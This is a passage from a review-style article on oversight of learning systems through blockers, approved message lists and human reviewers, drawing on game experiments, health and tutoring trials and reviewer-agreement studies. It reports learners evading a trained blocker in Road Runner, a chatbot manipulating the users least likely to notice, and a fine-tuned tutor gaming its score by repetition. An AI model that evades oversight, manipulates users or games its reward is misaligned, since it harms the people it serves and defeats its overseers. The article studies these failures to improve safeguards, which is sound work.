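Road Runner was harder partly because a player who dies at the right moment repeats part of the first level, which can earn more points than going on to the second. An early version of the blocker kept deaths rare for 16 million frames. Then the learner found that it could move along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and wait there to be killed. The blocker probably had few training examples of this, and the death rate rose almost to the rate without oversight. The researchers checked the 20,000 frames of training data, spent 20 minutes correcting labels and retrained the blocker.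 Deaths per frame fell from 0.002 to 0.0001.

But a reward for breaking the rule doesn't always defeat a blocker. The Pong blocker also worked on learners it had not been trained on, including one that had previously earned points for entering the forbidden zone, and it stopped every catastrophe. The rule in Pong concerns only the paddle's position, which is always visible. A rule against frightening a patient is much more like the one in Road Runner, because there are many ways to break it and some may look unlike anything the reviewers have seen.

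Saunders and colleagues also tested penalizing catastrophic actions without blocking them. In Pong and Road Runner, the penalty was larger than any reward the learner could gain, but catastrophes never stopped in any of the three games. The researchers traced the problem in Pong to forgetting. Once a learner avoids the forbidden zone, its new experience no longer includes the zone, and updates based on other situations can make the bad action likely again. Even after the learner had mastered the game, the probability of that action kept moving between one in a billion and three in ten. The program stopped attempting it only when the researchers switched off learning and made the program always take its most probable action, which isn't an option for a message service that keeps learning from its users.

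The main obstacle was human labour. The time needed is the number of catastrophes the blocker has to learn from, times the number of frames a person watches per catastrophe, times the seconds per frame. For Pong, this was 120 × 166 × 0.8 seconds, or about 4.4 hours. The person watched only 166 frames per catastrophe because an untrained learner keeps trying the forbidden action. With a learner that already mostly avoided it, a person would watch about 100,000 frames per catastrophe, which would take 110 days without a break. In the game Montezuma's Revenge, a learner might need 100 million frames to reach all the ledges it could fall from. Saunders and colleagues estimated that watching them would take a year or more.

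Those estimates assume that the blocker starts with no knowledge and that a person watches everything, but neither is necessary any more. Williams and colleagues gave their filter written instructions instead of thousands of labelled examples. This saves labour, but the filter's mistakes show that it is still unreliable. People reviewing a fixed set of messages have less need for a blocker, because at a minute per decision they can review 128 messages for each of ten states in about 21 hours.

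### Limits learned from comments, comparisons and corrections

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Constrained Interactive Recommendation with Natural Language Feedback*, built a shoe recommender that learns from customers' written comments which suggestions are acceptable. If a customer has asked for ankle boots, for example, it shouldn't later suggest sandals. A classifier estimates whether each shoe contradicts the customer's earlier comments. The recommender skips shoes that probably do, and it receives a penalty for contradictions during training. This penalty automatically grows when contradictions are too common and shrinks when they are rare.

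The researchers simulated the customers with a program trained on comments that people had written about pairs of shoes. They compared three recommenders over 100 sessions each, using shoes that hadn't appeared in training.

| Recommender | Contradictions per session | Suggestions until success | Success within 10 suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 70.0 | 26.8 | 19% |
| Fixed rule: match every feature mentioned | 16.5 | 12.7 | 52% |
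| Learned limit | 11.3 | 10.9 | 74% |

Both limits were far better than none. The program clearly found the right shoe sooner with the learned limit than with the fixed rule, but with standard errors of 2 to 3, the difference in contradictions could be due to chance. With either limit, the program succeeded within 30 suggestions in 94% of sessions. The fixed rule probably allowed contradictions because the program had to guess the features of new shoes from pictures, which is similar to applying an approved list to the wrong state.

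Zhang and colleagues also used the method to train a program that writes restaurant reviews, with a penalty for negative ones. The penalty was the program's only restraint, and it reduced the share of negative reviews from 40% to 10%. These limits concern what a customer wants, so they can't replace a reviewer's judgement, since a reader who asks for miracle cures would get more of them.

Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026) argue that constant oversight of a learner is usually too much work for people. In *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, they reduce that work by moving it into a simulator, which their program first builds from recordings of a car-racing game. A person then drives in the simulator for a few minutes, and may go onto the grass or hit other cars because no real car is involved. Afterwards, someone compares pairs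 of short clips, says which is better, and notes whether safety was the reason.

The reason affects how strongly the program learns from each comparison. It gives each clip a total reward, R₁ or R₂, and predicts that a person will prefer the first with probability:

e^R₁ / (e^R₁ + e^R₂)

Training moves this probability towards a label. In one suggested setting, the label is 0.75 if the first clip is better for an ordinary reason, such as faster progress, and 1 if the second clip is unsafe. A probability of 0.75 corresponds to a reward difference of ln 3, or about 1.1, so training stops widening the gap there. No finite difference gives a probability of exactly 1, so training keeps pushing the unsafe clip's reward down.

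In experiments with real people giving the feedback, safety reasons could make the car significantly safer, but they sometimes worsened performance or another aspect of safety. The feedback improves the reward, but the program can still choose an unsafe action if the reward or the simulator is wrong. People also only had to recognise visible dangers, such as grass, potholes and other cars. Comparing two messages to a patient is harder when the harm appears days later.

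*ReF-HIL* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that a physical robot may now need little practice to learn a task. For each of five tasks, such as unscrewing a bottle cap or inserting a plug, a person gave 20 demonstrations and then corrected the robot as it practised. The robot reached a 90% success rate after 18 to 63 minutes of active training, and its final success rates were between 91.7% and 100%.

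Luo and colleagues call part of their method a Human Action Fence. The program learns from the demonstrations and corrections to score how close a movement is to what people do in that situation. A movement is inside the fence if it scores at least 90% as high as a reference movement learned from successful human examples. The program can improve on what people did by using movements inside the fence, but it rates any movement outside the fence below the reference movement, and lower the further away it is.

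This makes learning faster, but the fence works through the program's estimates and doesn't physically stop the robot. It also relies on similar actions having similar effects. That is often true of a robot arm, but instructions that differ by a single word, such as "take one tablet" and "take two tablets", can have different effects.

### Where to ask for a new output

Learned limits remove outputs, but the approved list may also lack good ones. *Where to Add Actions in Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Mandel, Liu and colleagues, 2017) describes a program that can ask a person to write a new output for one state at a time. Because the person's time is limited, the program has to identify the states where a new output would help most.

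The benefit of asking about a state is the average amount by which a new output would raise the state's value. A new output that is worse than the existing ones adds nothing, because the learner can ignore it. Let V be the value of the state with its existing outputs and Vmax the highest value it could have. A new output can add at most Vmax − V, so the benefit is at most this gap times the probability that the new output is better than all the existing ones.

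To estimate that probability, Mandel and colleagues start as though they had already seen one success and one failure. None of the n existing outputs beats the best of them, so each counts as another failure. That makes one success in n + 2 attempts, and the score for the state is:

(Vmax − V)/(n + 2)

Suppose one state has a gap of 0.4 and two outputs, and another has a gap of 0.6 and six outputs. The first scores 0.4/4 = 0.1 and the second 0.6/8 = 0.075, so the program selects the first state for its next query, even though the second has more room for improvement. If two new outputs for the first state bring no improvement, its score falls to 0.4/6 = 0.067, and the program selects the second.

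The program also uses an optimistic estimate of V. If the existing outputs have had few trials, V is high and the gap is small, so the program waits. One of those outputs may already be good enough, and more trials will show whether it is. The score depends only on the state itself, because a program that looked for the largest immediate gain overall would ignore an output that leads to a promising state whose own outputs are still poor.

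Mandel and colleagues tested the score on a chain of six states, a maze with 36 states, and a task with over a million possible actions. Each state started with one action, and every 20 episodes a simulated expert added another to a state the program selected. Averaged over 1,000 runs, selecting states by the score worked better than selecting them at random or selecting the most visited ones. In the six-state chain, selecting the most visited states did worse than selecting at random, because many of those states had no room for improvement.

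The method also worked when the expert was poor. In one test, the better an action was, the less likely the expert was to suggest it. A program that picked among the suggestions at random got worse as the list grew, but the learner did very well because it found the few good ones. This suggests that dull or useless outputs on an approved list are not a serious problem, but if a writer occasionally supplies a harmful message that earns a high reward, the learner will find that too.

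The score can also direct writers to the wrong state, because it measures need by reward. Suppose users in the diabetes service who report dizziness take 90% of their doses the next day, and those who have missed a dose take 60%. If the maximum reward is 1 and the dizziness state has one approved message, it scores 0.1/3 = 0.033. The missed-dose state, with three approved messages, scores 0.4/5 = 0.08. The service would therefore ask writers for another reminder, although it most needs the missing advice on low blood sugar.

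### Which restrictions to keep

People often know that some restriction would help without knowing exactly which one. A film recommender should offer variety, but that could mean two genres in the last five films or three in the last ten. *Constraint Sampling Reinforcement Learning* (Mu, Theocharous and colleagues, 2021) describes a program that takes several candidate restrictions from people and learns which to keep. Each candidate lists the permitted actions in every state, as A(s) does, and has its own learner. One candidate can impose no restriction.

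Before each episode, the program gives every learner a score equal to its average reward so far plus a bonus that shrinks the more it is used. Suppose that after 104 episodes one learner has averaged 0.6 over 100 of them and another 0.5 over 4. With the paper's formula, the bonuses are 0.22 and 1.08, so the totals are 0.82 and 1.58, and the program uses the second learner for the next episode. All the learners can then train on the result of that episode.

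The program drops a restriction when that restriction's learner has stopped changing much, another learner has a higher average reward, and a less strict version of the same restriction is still available. The last condition protects against mistakes, because the less strict version still allows every policy that the dropped restriction allowed.

Mu and colleagues tested this method in four simulators, three of them based on real data. The table shows how many episodes two other methods needed to reach 90% of the best reward, as a multiple of the number this method needed.

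| Simulator | Candidate restrictions | Learning without restrictions | Choosing restrictions but never dropping any |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra exercises | 13 sets of prerequisites | more than 20 | 3.0 |
| Film recommendations | 12 rules about variety | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| HIV treatment | 7 based on treating other patient groups | 5.5 | 27 |
| Landing a spacecraft | 10 based on other pilots' policies | 2.7 | 5.2 |

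Restrictions helped most with the algebra exercises, where the program had 51 problems to choose from. But the strictest set of prerequisites, used alone, soon led to a policy well below the best. In the HIV simulator, every restriction ruled out the best policy, so dropping restrictions mattered most there. The program still reached 90% of the best reward sooner than an unrestricted learner, presumably because the flawed restrictions excluded many bad choices early on.

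The researchers distinguish these restrictions, which exist to speed up learning, from safety constraints. The distinction is essential for an approved list because the method drops restrictions that lower reward. A ban on the false headline about curing diabetes lowers clicks, so the program would learn to drop the ban.

A service can use the method safely if every candidate lies within the approved list. For example, the clinic could test whether to send "go for a walk" at most twice a week or at most four times, while the mask blocks that message for dizzy users throughout. The approved list would be the loosest candidate, so users couldn't receive an unapproved message whatever the program dropped. The experiment would also show whether the stricter rule reduces reward, which the loss bound can't show without data.

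### What simulated people leave out

A simulation can show that a learner will find a harmful strategy if users respond in a certain way, but not how many real users respond that way. Williams and colleagues chose the 2% figure in their study rather than estimating how many people are vulnerable. They argue that their results matter as long as a small minority gives such feedback, which is plausible. They also cite experiments by Wen and colleagues, where similar effects appeared when real people rated a model's answers in lower-stakes tasks.

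The recommender studies depend more heavily on their assumptions. Kasirzadeh and Evans assumed, based on research into social media, that articles from the other side polarise readers. If such articles made readers more moderate, the program's strategy would have lost clicks. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* uses a setting chosen so that a planning program would act on its incentive to manipulate, and acknowledges that not every real setting has this property.

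Simulated users built from language models have the same weakness. *Quantifying the Potential to Escape Filter Bubbles* (2025) gives its simulated users written instructions. One version is to rely heavily on the recommender and start with its top suggestions, and another is to watch some things outside their usual taste. A researcher who used only one version could mistake the effect of the instructions for an effect of the recommender.

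Real people may also resist manipulation. Earlier models assume that users take in everything recommended to them, but *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) considers users who sometimes deliberately ignore recommendations to protect their preferences. Resistance could reduce the reward a system gets from manipulation, but it would mainly protect people who notice the manipulation, and Williams and colleagues' chatbot singled out the users least likely to notice it.

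Experiments on real platforms avoid these assumptions, but *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (2025) notes that such experiments depend on what the platform allows and often cover only a short period. They have also produced conflicting findings on whether recommenders narrow what people consume. Slow changes in belief are hard to study with either method, because a simulation has to assume how they happen and a short experiment may end before they appear.

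Simulated experts differ from real experts even more than simulated users differ from real users. The standard expert in Mandel and colleagues' experiments draws a random action whenever the program requests one. A nurse asked to write a twentieth reminder about the same missed dose might be tired, repeat an earlier reminder or write one that suits a different state. Mandel and colleagues leave open how and when to present such requests to people. Their simulations also measure quality only by reward, so no simulated expert could add an output that earned a high reward but harmed the user, which is the most important mistake for an approved list.

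## Trials with patients and students

In several trials, a learning program has chosen among outputs that people had prepared for real patients and students. These users can misread a message, ignore it or drop out of the study, which simulated users do only if a programmer has planned for it. The trials give good evidence that a restricted learner can still improve results, especially in teaching. The evidence about safety is much weaker, because none of the trials compared a restricted learner with an unrestricted one, and most did not report whether users were harmed.

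### Separating the learner from its messages

In the diabetes trial, called REINFORCE, Lauffenburger and colleagues randomly assigned 60 patients with high blood sugar to two groups, both of which used electronic pill bottles. For six months, 29 patients received a daily text selected by the program. The other 31 received only an introductory text and reminders to reconnect a pill bottle that had been offline for a week.

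The researchers based their 128 texts on interviews and behavioural research. They describe no rule that excluded a text in particular states. Even when a patient had already taken that day's medication, the program used this fact only to predict which features would work best.

Patients who received texts took 74.3% of their doses on average, compared with 67.7% for the others, a difference of 6.6 percentage points. After the researchers adjusted for differences between the groups, such as education and number of medications, it grew to 13.6 points, with a 95% interval from 1.7 to 27.1. The result depends heavily on this adjustment, because the published averages and standard deviations imply an interval of about −9 to 22 points for the unadjusted difference, which includes zero. The researchers had planned for a standard deviation of 12.5 points, but the actual figure was about 30, so the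 trial was too small for its purpose.

Even the adjusted result doesn't show that the learner helped, because the control group received no messages and any daily reminder might have worked as well. Lauffenburger and colleagues chose not to include a group that received generic texts, partly to test the largest effect the program could have, and they acknowledge that the trial can't measure what personalisation added.

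At first, the program more often sent texts about the consequences of missing doses, and later it sent more positive ones. Patients took about 90% of their doses on days when the text included feedback on their past week, compared with 76% to 81% on days with the other features. But the program selected who received that feedback, and it may have selected people who were already taking their tablets.

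The paper reports adherence but no measure of harm. Adherence can't exceed 100%, so a patient who took an extra tablet after a reminder would look the same as one who took the right number.

Adding a third group to a trial can separate the learner's effect from that of the messages. Aguilera and colleagues compared messages selected by a learner, messages selected at random, and the app alone in a trial with diabetes patients. *The Impact of an Adaptive mHealth Intervention*, a later analysis of the trial, explains that the random group received two texts a day from a message bank, one with feedback on step counts and one with encouragement. The app-only group received a weekly request to report their mood. The difference between the learner's group and the random group measures what the learner added, and the difference between the random group and the app-only group measures the effect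 of the messages alone. However, the main outcome was step counts, so this design can show whether the learner helped but not whether there was harm.

By far the largest test took place in online science lessons. In *Learning to Optimize Feedback for One Million Students*, Schmucker, Pachapurkar and colleagues (2025) describe a tutoring system run by the CK-12 Foundation, an American non-profit. When a student answers a question incorrectly, the system shows one piece of help before a second attempt. Subject experts wrote all the help and gave each question its own list of options, usually three to seven. An option might be a hint, a paragraph from the lesson, definitions of keywords, the first letter of the answer or no help at all. Each list works like an approved list A(s), with the question as the state s, although the experts were matching help to questions rather than guarding against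 harm.

For several months, the system picked from each list at random, making more than 23.8 million selections. The researchers then calculated how well students did after each option. Their reward gave a weight of 0.4 to whether the second attempt was correct and 0.6 to an estimate of the student's ability over the whole session. Because the ability estimate was noisy, the program used the combined reward only for questions where a statistical test showed that one option was clearly best. For the other questions, it chose the option after which students most often got the second attempt right.

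The researchers then froze the learned choices and compared them with random ones in 166,000 practice sessions with new students. Both groups received help from the same lists, so any difference came from how the system chose. In biology, students got 68.3% of second attempts right with the learned choices and 58.5% with random ones. They reached the target of ten correct answers in 71.2% of sessions with the learned choices and 67.6% with random ones. Both measures were higher with the learned choices in all six courses, although the difference in completed physics sessions, 48.6% compared with 47.5%, could be due to chance.

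This took a lot of data. Schmucker and colleagues cite an earlier study in which a bandit, with an average of 6.5 observations for each piece of help, did only slightly better than random choice. Their own analysis included only questions with at least 100 observations per option.

Adapting the help to each student added almost nothing. The researchers tested about 7,500 pieces of help and found a significant benefit from personalisation for only four. If that held elsewhere, reviewers would need to distinguish fewer states. But most of the questions tested recall, and a hint that suits one student is rarely dangerous for another. An otherwise good message can harm a patient who is dizzy, so reviewers of health messages can't merge states just because their average rewards are similar.

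### Approved help that didn't help

The random stage also showed which of the experts' material was useless. For one biology question about membrane proteins, about 900 students received each option.

| Help shown | Correct on second attempt |
|---|---|
| None | 31.3% |
| Hint: what the prefix "mono-" means | 69.3% |
| Hint: what the word "integral" means | 25.5% |
| Definitions of "cytoplasm" and "protein" | 25.9% |
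| Paragraph from the lesson | 77.4% |

Experts had prepared all of this help, and every item was relevant to the question. Yet students who saw the second hint or the definitions did worse than students who received no help. Across 1,336 biology questions, help raised the success rate on second attempts by 6.1 percentage points on average, but many of the help items did not raise it.

Authors can use results like these to decide what to rewrite, starting with the 15.4% of biology questions that accounted for 80% of the wrong answers. This feedback is useful for an approved list because reviewers can judge whether a hint is accurate and relevant more easily than they can predict whether it will work. The method requires "no help" as an option. Without it, the system could have ranked the hints but not shown that some were worse than nothing. The diabetes service could make the same comparison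 by sometimes sending no message, in states where that is safe.

The data can reveal only problems that affect the measured outcome. A hint with a false statement would score well if it happened to lead students to the right answer. The choice of measure also affects which help looks best. In the example, the paragraph produced the most correct second attempts. Students who saw the "mono-" hint had a higher average ability score for the session, but that difference could be due to chance.

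Finding the bad hints this way also meant showing each of them to more than 900 students. That is acceptable when the harm is a second wrong answer. A clinic couldn't reasonably test a doubtful message about tablets on 900 patients, so it would have to rely more on reviewers beforehand.

### When the software fails

A learning system can also fail for reasons unrelated to learning. *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes Oralytics, an app that encourages people at risk of dental disease to brush their teeth. The trial enrolled 79 patients from dental clinics in Los Angeles for 70 days each. Twice a day, the system decided whether to send a prompt before the patient's usual brushing time.

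*Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials* (Trella, Nahum-Shani and colleagues, 2024) describes a toothbrushing trial in which the learner chose whether to send a prompt but not what it said. Another program drew each prompt at random from three categories: winning a gift, winning a gift for a favourite charity, and either a question and answer in the morning or feedback on earlier brushing in the evening. The learner could send a prompt or stay silent in every state, because both choices were acceptable. The researchers also kept the probability of a prompt away from 0 and 1 so that they would have enough data on both choices. The paper notes that in trials where an action could have side effects, such as giving a drug, the patient's current state limits the available actions, which is the same principle as an approved list.

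The Oralytics team prepared a fallback for each of three kinds of failure, and the trial needed all of them.

| Fault | People affected | Fallback |
|---|---|---|
| The learning service crashed, for two days in November 2023 and two in January 2024 | 23 and 24 | The app followed the last schedule it had received |
| The service couldn't read its own database, on three occasions | 1, 1 and 5 | The service scheduled each prompt with a probability of one half |
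| Data on app use was missing or unreadable, on two occasions | 1 and 1 | The service stored the affected data but didn't learn from it |

The first fallback was possible because every morning the service sent each phone a schedule covering up to 70 days, instead of a single decision. *Effective Monitoring of Online Decision-Making Algorithms in Digital Intervention Implementation* (Trella, Ghosh and colleagues, 2024) reports that one of the data faults arose because, as more people joined the trial, the service made so many requests for data that another part of the system stopped responding to them.

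The fallbacks didn't prevent every failure. The program that sent schedules to the phones once timed out too early and sent some participants blank schedules. Staff noticed on a dashboard that only a few people had prompts scheduled, and engineers fixed the fault on the next working day. A separate error spoiled the stored data of seven participants.

The same paper describes a more worrying fault in MiWaves, an app designed to help people aged 18 to 25 use less cannabis. On the first day of its trial, staff removed some participants who had signed up fraudulently, but the learning program didn't receive this information, so its list of participants was wrong and it assigned one person's treatment to another. In another case, a participant travelled to a different time zone and missed a check-in, and the program then had the wrong time of day for that person. Engineers fixed the first fault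 within a day and the second within two working days.

Both apps could only send a prompt or stay silent, so these errors probably did little damage. They could be serious in messages about medication, and a mask would not catch them because it would correctly apply the approved list for the wrong patient or the wrong time. The Oralytics fallbacks would also be risky for such messages, since an old schedule might contain "take your tablet" for a patient who has since reported dizziness, and a random choice could select the same message. For the diabetes service, the safe fallback is a message that reviewers have approved in every state, such as "call your clinic".

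The Oralytics trial had no separate control group. Its registry entry, *Micro-Randomized Trial to Optimize Digital Oral Health Behavior Change Interventions (DCBI)*, describes a single group in which each participant is randomised every morning and evening to receive a prompt or no prompt. Researchers can therefore compare occasions with and without a prompt, but they can't compare people who had the learner with people who didn't.

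To find out whether the program had learned anything, Trella, Zhang and colleagues reran the trial 500 times in a simulator where prompts had no effect in a given state. In the real trial, the program came to favour prompts in the evening for people who had brushed poorly, had received few prompts and hadn't opened the app the day before. The simulations showed that this preference was stronger than chance would explain, but an equally promising trend for a similar state in the morning was consistent with chance.

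The main harm the Oralytics team watched for was sending people too many prompts. Staff checked the counts every day, and the learner's reward included a penalty for prompting too often. Neither the Oralytics team nor the MiWaves team detected an unreasonable number of prompts.

A larger Oralytics trial is under way. Tundra Space's *Personalized Digital Behavior Change Interventions to Optimize Oral Hygiene Behaviors* lists 230 participants and a completion date of September 2027. According to Veeva's *Personalized digital coaching for oral hygiene adherence randomized controlled trial*, one group will get standard instruction and feedback, and the other will also get coaching that the learning system adjusts. As in REINFORCE, a better result in the second group could come from the coaching messages themselves or from the system's adjustments.

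### Messages that users rate as helpful

The field study by Hofer and colleagues relied on people's opinions of the messages, whereas Oralytics and REINFORCE used devices to measure behavior. Each day for four weeks, participants described their day in an app, received one message about exercise and rated its helpfulness from 1 to 5. The app randomly chose one of five methods to produce each message. Two methods sent templates written by psychologists, and three had a language model rewrite a template.

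| Method | Ratings | Mean helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Template, chosen at random | 181 | 2.62 |
| Template, chosen by a bandit | 191 | 2.76 |
| Language model chooses the kind of message and rewrites it | 188 | 3.79 |
| Bandit chooses the kind of message, language model rewrites it | 183 | 3.79 |
| Language model does both and sees earlier messages and ratings | 198 | 3.89 |

Rewriting raised the average rating by about one point. Users perceived no added benefit from the bandit. Its templates scored only slightly higher than random ones, and the language model did equally well with and without it. One reason may be that the model already tended to write the most popular kind of message. When it could choose the topic, it wrote about the benefits of exercise 60% to 70% of the time, and users gave those messages an average of 3.74, compared with 2.93 for messages about the harms of inactivity.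 The bandit also had fewer than 200 ratings to learn from in each version.

The study is a weak test of approved messages in general. It used only four kinds of message, and the wording of each template never changed, so users kept receiving the same few sentences. The templates also could not address what people wrote, even when one person mentioned the death of a close relative. A larger approved list with suitable messages for grief, illness or a bad day might have scored much better.

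Many participants dropped out. Of the 93 people who enrolled, 54 completed at least one daily assessment and 28 completed the final questionnaire. Those 54 gave 941 ratings, out of a possible 1,512 if each had rated one message a day for 28 days. Hofer and colleagues point out that the people who stayed gave plenty of low ratings, so the sample wasn't limited to satisfied users. Still, someone who stopped because a message upset them would leave no further ratings. Part of the study fell in the students' exam period. Song and colleagues, who analysed the same study, could not tell whether participants' motivation had changed, because too few had completed matching surveys before and after it.

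Helpfulness ratings are also a poor measure of safety. People rate a message soon after reading it, before acting on it, and may not notice a false claim. A dizzy patient might give the highest rating to a warm, personal message that tells him to take his tablet and lie down, even if taking it is unsafe. In the simulations by Williams and colleagues, the users who rewarded encouragement for harmful behaviour were those who most wanted it.

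Learning how a message was produced can also change how people rate it. In interviews, nine participants ranked ten messages, learned how the app had produced each one, and ranked the same messages again. Messages from the basic language-model version dropped in the second ranking, while templates chosen by the bandit rose.

Rare harm can also go unnoticed in an average. The language model produced the 569 rated messages in the last three rows of the table. Even if an expert had read them all and found none harmful, the true rate of harmful messages could be as high as about one in 190. A message can also harm one person while helping another. One participant said comparisons with other people could be helpful or harmful depending on their mood. Reviewers could approve such comparisons only for days when the user reports a good mood, since the app already measured mood daily.

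### Checking messages before or after sending

Since 2025, researchers have also published trials in which staff read everything a language model wrote. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* reports a trial with 165 pupils in British secondary schools. When a pupil started a tutoring session, the platform randomly assigned either a human tutor or Google's LearnLM model. Before each of the model's messages was sent, a human tutor approved, edited or replaced it. Pupils who had worked with the supervised model were 5.5 percentage points more likely to solve a new kind of problem than those who had worked with a human tutor alone.

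This result applies to the model and the tutor together, because no group used the model unsupervised. Even if none of the 3,617 drafts was harmful, the true rate of harmful drafts could be as high as about one in 1,200. *The Path to Conversational AI Tutors* (2026), a review of the field, is cautious about the trial and concludes that even specially trained models may not reliably judge what a student needs without human oversight.

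The other main example is Therabot, a chatbot that writes its own replies to people with mental health problems. The Center for Technology and Behavioral Health's *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment* describes a trial with 210 adults who had depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. Some used the chatbot for four weeks with daily reminders, and the others went on a waiting list. Symptoms fell significantly more in the chatbot group at both four and eight weeks.

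Published accounts differ on when staff checked the replies. The Star's *This therapist helped clients feel better. It was AI* (2025) reports that a person reviewed every message before the user received it. *Mental health AI chatbot rivals human* (2025) reports that researchers and clinicians examined every reply and contacted the patient directly if one was inappropriate. They would have had little reason to contact a patient who never received the reply, so they probably checked replies after patients received them.

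Staff stepped in 13 times because of inappropriate replies, such as medical advice, and 15 times because of safety concerns, such as a user expressing suicidal thoughts. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reports a control group of 104, which leaves 106 people with the chatbot. They sent an average of 260 messages each, about 27,500 in total, so staff corrected a reply roughly once per 2,100 messages. The true rate of poor replies may be higher, since this counts only those that staff noticed and acted on.

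Checking replies after they were sent let people converse without waiting for a reviewer. It also produced a record of harmful or inappropriate replies, which most of the other trials lack. But users had already read the bad replies, and a later correction could come too late for advice about a dose, though it may be enough for a clumsy remark about sleep. Therabot handled the most urgent case differently, directing users who mentioned suicide or self-harm to a crisis line. A service can use an approved response like this for a few dangerous states and let a model write the rest.

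### The missing comparison

To find out whether an approved list prevents harm, researchers would need to give two groups the same learner, reward and stock of messages, and restrict which messages the learner can choose in each state for only one group. In the diabetes service, they could count extra doses and episodes of low blood sugar. Clinicians who had not been told which group each patient was in could also judge whether each message suited the patient who received it.

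The trial would have to be large, because harmful messages are rare. Suppose an unrestricted learner sends one harmful message per 1,000, and a restricted learner still sends one per 10,000 because reviewers sometimes make mistakes. Each group would need about 10,600 messages for an 80% chance of detecting this difference, and more if the harmful messages cluster in a few patients. REINFORCE sent 5,143 messages in total. The tutoring platform, however, collected its 166,000 test sessions in about six weeks, so a large service could easily reach that size.

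Ethics is the harder obstacle, since researchers can't knowingly let a program send patients messages that reviewers have rejected as dangerous. They could run the comparison with students instead, giving one group hints that experts had reviewed and the other group unreviewed hints from a language model. The worst outcomes would usually be confusion or a wrong fact, which a teacher could correct. The results might not apply to medicine, but they would at least show what effect the review had.

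In a clinic, an unrestricted learner could choose messages without sending them, while patients received only approved ones. Reviewers could count how many of the unsent messages would have been harmful. But the learner would get no responses to these messages, so the trial couldn't show whether rewards would gradually lead it to choose harmful ones.

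## How reliably people review outputs

The mask enforces reviewers' decisions exactly, including the wrong ones. Suppose a clinic's reviewer goes through a stock containing 200 harmful pairs of state and output, and has a 1% chance of wrongly approving each one. She would wrongly approve two on average, and the chance that she approves at least one is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%.

If the service requires approval from two reviewers whose errors are independent, both approve a given harmful pair with probability 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, and the chance of any false approval among the 200 falls to about 2%. Real reviewers would probably do worse, because they often make mistakes on the same pairs.

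### How often experts agree

Studies of reviewers usually report Cohen's kappa, which measures how far two people agree beyond what chance would produce. Suppose two nurses each approve 90 of the same 100 pairs. They both approve 85 and both refuse 5, so they agree on 90%. If each had approved 90 pairs at random, they would still have agreed on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%. Kappa divides the agreement they achieved beyond chance by the most they could have achieved:

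κ = (0.90 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) = 0.44

A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (Afrasyab, 2026) also reports Gwet's AC1, because kappa drops when nearly every item is acceptable. The nurses would score 0.88 on AC1. For an approved list, kappa is the more useful warning. Of the 15 pairs that at least one nurse refused, they agreed on refusing only 5. *VeriFact* (2025) found a similar pattern when clinicians checked statements against patients' records. They mostly agreed on which statements the record supported, and most of their disagreement concerned statements that at least one of them had rejected or couldn't find in the record.

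Experts agree more on narrow questions than on broad ones. In *SycoEval-EM* (2026), two clinicians judged whether chatbots had given in to simulated patients in 95 conversations, with a kappa of 0.94. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), pairs of annotators judged whether a chatbot's reply broke one particular rule about harmful behaviour, with a kappa of 0.76. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues, 2026), ten physicians judged the broader question of whether answers were medically correct and complete, and the average kappa between two physicians was 0.61.

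Teaching material is even harder to review reliably. In *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (2026), most kappas between people rating feedback to students were only somewhat above 0.4. In *How Well Does AI-Generated Feedback Work?* (2026), teachers showed limited agreement on whether corrections to essays were valid and factual, and little agreement on most other criteria.

The largest body of evidence comes from HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of medical conversations with chatbots, in which physicians judged whether each reply met a stated criterion. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reports that the physicians disagreed on 22.5% of 29,511 cases. Since 77% of the verdicts were favourable, this corresponds to a kappa of a little under 0.4. The physician's identity explained only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, so differences in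 strictness were not the main cause of the disagreement. Physicians split on borderline replies but agreed on those that were clearly good or bad.

Missing context or ambiguous wording multiplied the odds that reviewers disagreed by about 2.5, while genuine medical uncertainty made no difference. People reviewing outputs in advance lack context when a state such as "missed a dose" leaves out when the next dose is due. Telling reviewers more about the state may therefore help more than choosing different reviewers.

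### Why errors are not independent

The calculation for two reviewers is too optimistic if some harmful pairs are harder to judge than others. Suppose 190 of the 200 harmful pairs are so obviously bad that nobody approves them, and a reviewer has a 20% chance of approving each of the other ten. The average error rate is still 1%. Even if the two reviewers judge independently, they both approve a given hard pair with probability 0.04. The second reviewer still helps a lot, but the chance of at least one false approval is 1 − 0.96¹⁰, or 34%, much higher than the 2% calculated earlier.

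Reviewers also share training, guidelines and blind spots. If the description of the state doesn't mention dizziness, neither nurse can take it into account, and adding a third nurse who reads the same description won't help.

### How a learner magnifies a false approval

Suppose reviewers mistakenly approve one harmful message in a list of ten for some state, and the service sends 10,000 messages in that state. If the service chose evenly, it would send the harmful message 1,000 times. A learner that explores by choosing at random one time in ten would send it about 100 times if another message earns more reward, but about 9,100 times if the harmful message earns the most. The number of false approvals is therefore a poor measure of the danger. Confident, friendly wording may also persuade both reviewers and users, and then the harmful messages that reviewers miss would tend to be the ones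 the learner sends most often.

Dominguez Figaredo and Fernández De la Cruz (2026), in *The learner who does not learn*, found that training can exploit a gap in reviewers' criteria. They devised a score for how well each of a tutor's choices suited the student, then fine-tuned a model to correct the cases where an AI tutor had scored worst. On a scale from −1 to 1, the average score rose from 0.05 to 0.42. But the average rating from 31 educators, who didn't know which version they were rating, fell from 4.46 to 3.03. The score was calculated for each choice separately, so the model could maximise it by repeating the best choice throughout a lesson, and it did so in every case. The educators noticed the repetition, which the criteria didn't cover.

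### When a machine makes the first suggestion

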